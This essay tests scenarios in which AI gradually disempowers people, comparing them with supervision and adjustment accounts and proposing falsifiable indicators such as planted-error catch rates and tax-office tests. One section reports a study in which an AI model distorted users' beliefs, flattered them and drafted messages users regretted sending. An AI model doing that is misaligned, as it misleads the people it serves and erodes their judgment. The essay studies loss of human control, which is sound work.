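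The bet could also lose even if the memo is right. In Citrini's memo, the S&P 500 falls 38 percent from a peak in October 2026, but the contract measures the fall from the level in February. If the index rose by 15 percent in between, it would end at 1.15 × 0.62, or 71 percent, of its February level. That is a fall of 29 percent, just short of what the contract requires. The memo's 10.2 percent unemployment figure appears in a document dated June 30, 2028, the last day before the deadline. If the spiral ran six months late, traders would receive the same payout as if it had never happened.

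The market is still useful, because each condition is clear and the labour share in particular seldom moves so far in an ordinary recession. But a contract on the memo's mechanism, in which companies spend more on AI as their sales fall, would test the memo better. Suppose that pattern has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the memo is right and a 20 percent chance in an ordinary recession. Seeing it would multiply the memo's odds by 4, and a statistician could look for it in company accounts long before unemployment reached 10 percent.

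## How do gradual disempowerment scenarios fare on these tests?

Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment has no dates and no agreed sign that people have lost their influence, so nobody could write a contract like Kalshi's for its scenario. Readers can still judge the scenario by the standards that don't require an outcome.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Passes, rather easily | The six core claims can all be true together, but without dates a critic can't check whether each step leaves enough time for the next. |
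| Causal transparency | Passes in part | Most steps in the revenue chain have an actor with a motive, but the paper doesn't explain how owners lose control of their own AI systems or what finding would break each link. |
| Coverage | Weak by itself | The paper has milder and more extreme endings but none in which resistance slows the process, so it works best as an addition to sets that lack a slow loss of influence. |
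| Challenge to assumptions | Strong, but untested on readers | It questions the common belief that votes and laws alone keep governments responsive, but nobody has measured whether reading it improves anyone's judgment. |
| Decision relevance | Passes for a few choices | The thesis affects the form of an AI tax, limits on what AI systems may own and subsidies for human work, while the other remedies are at least partly worthwhile without it. |

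The milder outcomes are harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for outcomes in which people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, people struggle to afford land, energy or food in a rich economy. The paper compares relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in modern states. If incomes rose as people lost influence, most economic statistics would look good and would not reveal the loss.

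### Two rival accounts

One rival account is that people will keep control by supervising AI, as workers have supervised machines for decades. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) traces this pattern back to the autopilots of the 1950s and gives the example of machinists who once operated a mill by hand and now oversee it while it runs a program. An airline pilot may rarely touch the controls but still decides whether to turn back. On this account, people still make the decisions after machines take over the work, and they stay in charge as long as they understand enough to notice a mistake and have the authority to stop it. The paper doesn't extend the argument from workplaces to whole societies, but a supporter easily could.

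The other rival scenario is that AI will cause serious disruption and institutions will then adjust. Jedlička provides much of the material for it. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier automation. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly than the United States does, may also cope better with the disruption, so there may be no single worldwide process of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe.

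Economists have a less alarming scenario, in which the labour market adjusts to much of the change. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs. They think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although only about one worker in seven could move to a new job with little or no retraining.

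History gives more support to the adjustment account's claim that people will resist than to its claim that resistance will work. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but the machines stayed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these attacks were often short-lived. Jedlička also expects AI to create a bloc of companies and workers who depend on it and will defend it, so either side could win a conflict over AI.

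### What would separate the accounts?

All three accounts start with AI taking over work that people used to do. They differ on what happens when people try to take some of it back.

| System | Would separate disempowerment from both rivals | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | A law requires a person to approve large company investments, but the share that AI systems make without real approval keeps rising | Companies employ fewer office workers |
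| State | Governments that come to live on AI revenue follow majority opinion less often than before, and elections don't reverse this | Officials use AI to draft laws and answer letters |
| Culture | People get tools to block AI-made material that they regret consuming, but it takes up more and more of their time | AI systems make most new songs and articles |

Each observation in the middle column describes a failed attempt at correction. If people supervised AI, their approval of an investment would be more than a formality. If institutions adjusted, the law, the elections or the blocking tools would eventually work. The observations in the last column are about equally likely under all three accounts, so by the odds rule they barely change the odds between them.

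The word "eventually" makes the adjustment account hard to test, because a slow correction can look like a permanent failure. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence policy and public attitudes, and a critic in 1970 might have concluded that nobody would ever regulate them properly. One law that fails for five years is therefore weak evidence of disempowerment. A better test is to compare how long corrections take now with how long similar ones took before AI. If they used to take ten years on average and most now haven't worked after thirty, that would count against the adjustment account.

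### Missing jobs

A widely reported finding about AI and work belongs in the last column. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall mostly to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

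This fits disempowerment, which needs AI to replace workers. It also fits supervision, since one supervisor may do the work of several clerks, and the disruption that comes before adjustment. AI may not even be the main cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, and the 4.5 percent gap could be much smaller with a trend line drawn from different years.

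The figures on entry-level jobs are more useful. In the year ending June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. A general slowdown in hiring would reduce the number of postings but needn't change this share, although companies short of money may cut entry-level jobs first.

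If the decline continues, it will be a problem for the supervision account, because people usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon and so make people easier to replace. But the decline so far is small, and the Burning Glass Institute says in the report's subtitle that AI is opening new routes between jobs, as supporters of adjustment would expect.

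People are trying to adjust. One example is RAISE US, a nonprofit that started with the backing of two dozen large companies and philanthropies to help workers train for an economy with AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Irwin and Brown also describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, to spend revenue from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling prefers this to cash payments because workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them. The proposal would preserve some of the influence that people would lose through disempowerment, though the jobs would depend on AI revenue. All three accounts are compatible with such efforts, so only the success or failure of the efforts would help to choose between the accounts.

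There is some direct evidence of adjustment inside companies. Schmidt, Hampole and two colleagues, whose study MIT Sloan summarises, found that firms using AI grew faster. Even highly paid workers in roles heavily exposed to AI saw their share of total employment grow by about 3 percent over five years. The explanation is that AI made the firms more productive, and their growth helped sustain or even increase the number of people in these roles. That fits both rivals better than it fits disempowerment, but growth sustains these jobs only while companies still need people for some of the work. If AI becomes better than people at that work too, companies could keep growing without them.

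### Workers as supervisors

The best current evidence for the supervision account comes from a study of generative AI in more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Armstrong, Shah and their team at MIT interviewed the people developing AI applications and the managers and workers using them. Where companies introduced the tools, workers did less of a task themselves and spent more time overseeing it. For example, some customer service staff now monitor customers' conversations with a bot.

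The quality of these jobs may vary widely. Armstrong and Shah point out that people who oversee nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid work, while people who oversee factory machines often earn less. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills workers need.

Supporters of supervision would expect the shift to overseeing, but it could also be an early stage of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to direct AI systems for a while as competition pushes companies to give those systems more authority. The study also concerns control over tasks, whereas gradual disempowerment is mostly about decisions such as whether a company uses a bot and what it does with the savings. Someone who oversees a bot can correct a wrong refund but usually has no say in those decisions.

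Another of the study's findings is modest evidence against disempowerment. Companies used the tools in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of discretion. If competition already forced every company to hand over as much as it could, companies would probably use the tools in more similar ways. However, the tools were only about three years old, so competition had had little time to have this effect. Google, which sells AI, paid for part of the research.

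People can also keep the title of supervisor after they have stopped supervising. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi's argument that constant requests for approval may make people pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise. A company could check this by planting errors in the work its reviewers approve. Suppose they catch 45 of 50 planted errors in January but only 20 in December, with no change in their job description. If catch rates held up for years in many companies, that would support the supervision account. If they fell and companies saved money by ignoring the fall, that would support the disempowerment account.

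### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Researchers have also begun to look for disempowerment in how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the 2025 paper.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to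 steer by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers mostly measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. Some transcripts do show that users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Among conversations that users had submitted feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

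Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that people sometimes like what disempowers them, at least at first. This bears on one objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture, which was that harmful ideas will lose because people choose what they consume. A flattering friend might get high ratings too, so it would help to compare Claude with human advisers.

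The study fits disempowerment a little better than it fits supervision, since some users were following the AI system instead of directing it. But it is about individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe the loss of influence in the 2025 paper as more permanent and structural than what they studied. The study also fits adjustment, because a company has to find a problem before it can fix it. Later events would be better evidence. If Anthropic trained Claude to flatter people less and its users left for a more flattering rival, competition would have defeated the correction. If the users stayed and the problem became rarer, that would be adjustment.

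### How much influence is too much to lose?

Even with a perfect record of such events, people would still disagree about when humanity had become disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds for disempowerment as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. It also warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

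One theoretical paper, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), defines disempowerment for a single person who takes advice from an AI system as the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they attain on the path they follow. The measure has to reflect the person's ability to steer outcomes and ignore good luck. If two people enjoy the same dinner, but one chose it from a long menu and the other would have received it whatever they ordered, only the first had any power over the result. The definition is clear for one person with fixed aims, but a society has millions of people whose aims conflict.

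*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more practical criterion, that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People in that position can still hold formal authority. Critics could therefore test whether people can still reverse particular decisions, instead of looking for a single threshold.

Suppose a country's tax office switches off its AI systems for one week every year and measures what share of the usual tax returns its staff can process. The share falls from 80 percent in 2027 to 40 percent in 2031 and 5 percent in 2035. People could see from these results that a way back is disappearing, even if they disagreed about the year in which disempowerment began. Actually working without AI is better evidence than a plan for doing so, since an office may not know that it has lost an ability until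 it needs it. But the test would measure only what officials can do. Measuring citizens' influence would require other tests, such as how long a policy that most citizens want takes to become law.

### Indicators that stop working

Familiar statistics may lose their meaning as institutions change. Labour's share of national income, for example, could mislead in either direction. It might stay high because the government paid millions of people to approve decisions they didn't understand. It might also fall without any loss of influence, if most people owned shares in AI companies and voted as shareholders. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes a more ordinary version of the problem: jobs created by new technologies can be hard to capture in official data.

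Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These are worth collecting, but they can mislead too. Laws might become more complex because society has become more complex, and a company can easily record an AI system's decision as human if a manager clicked "approve".

The best protection is probably to pair each measure of whether a procedure is followed with a measure of whether it affects outcomes. Turnout shows whether people vote, and comparing polls with later policy shows whether voting makes a difference. If turnout holds steady while policy moves away from what voters want, that is a warning. Similarly, the number of approvals a supervisor signs could be paired with the share of planted errors the supervisor catches.

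These comparisons need a baseline from before AI does much of the work, and the baseline may be lower than people think. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when the majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. This casts doubt on the claim that institutions now serve people fairly well. A low score in 2040 would therefore be evidence of disempowerment by AI only if the score had fallen since the 2020s.

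### Judges whom AI has influenced

The people who judge the evidence in 2040 may have got much of their news, advice and company from AI systems. If those systems have made people comfortable with having less influence, the judges could agree that nothing is wrong. People who have lost influence might even feel they have gained it. For example, someone who types one sentence and gets a finished film may feel more powerful while deciding less and less of what is in it.

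Judges could write down their standards now, before AI has much more influence on them. For example, a panel in 2027 might decide that a government ignoring two election results in a row on the same question would count as a serious loss. A later panel would first apply that standard, then say separately whether it still agreed with it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* similarly measures loss against what the person could attain at the start.

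But people also change their values for good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. A panel from one of those cultures might have judged today's world a disaster. So if the old and new standards give different results, evaluators should investigate why people changed their minds, and shouldn't treat the difference alone as decisive.

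To help with that investigation, organisers could randomly choose half of several hundred volunteers to avoid AI systems for three months, then ask all of them to judge the same evidence. Different verdicts from the two halves would show that recent AI use affects the judgment. If the halves agreed, the result would be less informative, because both would still live among people, newspapers and schools that use AI. Comparing countries where AI spread at different times would reveal some of that wider influence, but not if AI had already spread everywhere.

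### One step rewritten so that it can fail

Here is part of the revenue chain rewritten as a scenario about Britain, with invented dates and figures:

> In the year to April 2032, the Treasury collects more from AI companies than from taxes on wages. In 2033, Parliament debates a bill that would require a civil servant to review every refusal of disability benefit. Two thirds of voters support it. The heads of the three largest AI companies tell the chancellor that they will move their operations abroad if it passes, and the government drops the bill. By 2036, AI systems decide 95 percent of claims, and the benefits department has closed its review offices. A new government wins the 2037 election on a promise to bring back human review. It gives up two years later because hardly anyone still knows how to do the work. This account is wrong if the Treasury comes to depend on AI companies and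 Parliament passes the bill anyway, or if the new government restores human review by 2040.

The fragment gives critics much more to examine. Anyone could check the Treasury's accounts in 2032, long before the scenario ends. The fragment also replaces "the state" with a chancellor who fears losing revenue and a government that fears losing an election, so a critic can ask why the fear of losing revenue prevails. The last step is a failed attempt at correction, which would count against both rivals.

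Writing the fragment also showed that the general version doesn't specify whether influence passes to AI or to other people. In the fragment, the winners in 2033 are the heads of three companies, so at that point voters have lost influence to other people, not to AI. According to the most detailed critique of the 2025 paper, this outcome is more likely. For everybody to lose influence, the scenario would need another step in which the three executives can no longer direct their own companies.

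However, the fragment covers very little of the original claim, because it is about one country, one benefit and one decade. Even if the thesis is right, events in Britain might have only a one in twenty chance of following this path, so it would barely count against the thesis if they didn't. A story about China would need quite different steps, because the finance minister there does not have to win an election.

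A claim about many countries would recover some of that generality. It might read, "By 2040, in most democracies that collect more tax from AI companies than from wages, policy follows majority opinion less often than it did in 2026, and the drop is larger than in other democracies." The claim fails if there is no such difference, and remains undecided if fewer than five countries come to depend on AI revenue. It tests the thesis better than the British story does, but it doesn't explain how a government stops responding to public opinion, so a critic would want both.

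Exact figures help only if someone can later check them against real ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity every year, which would halve it in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3 percent, which would halve capacity in 23 years, to 15 percent, which would halve it in 4. The 8 percent comes from studies of other subjects, such as how much knowledge companies lose when they outsource work. One cited result is a skill loss of 10 to 15 percent a month among people relying on AI, which would exceed 70 percent a year if it continued. The figures in the British fragment are also guesses, but the Treasury will publish the real ones.
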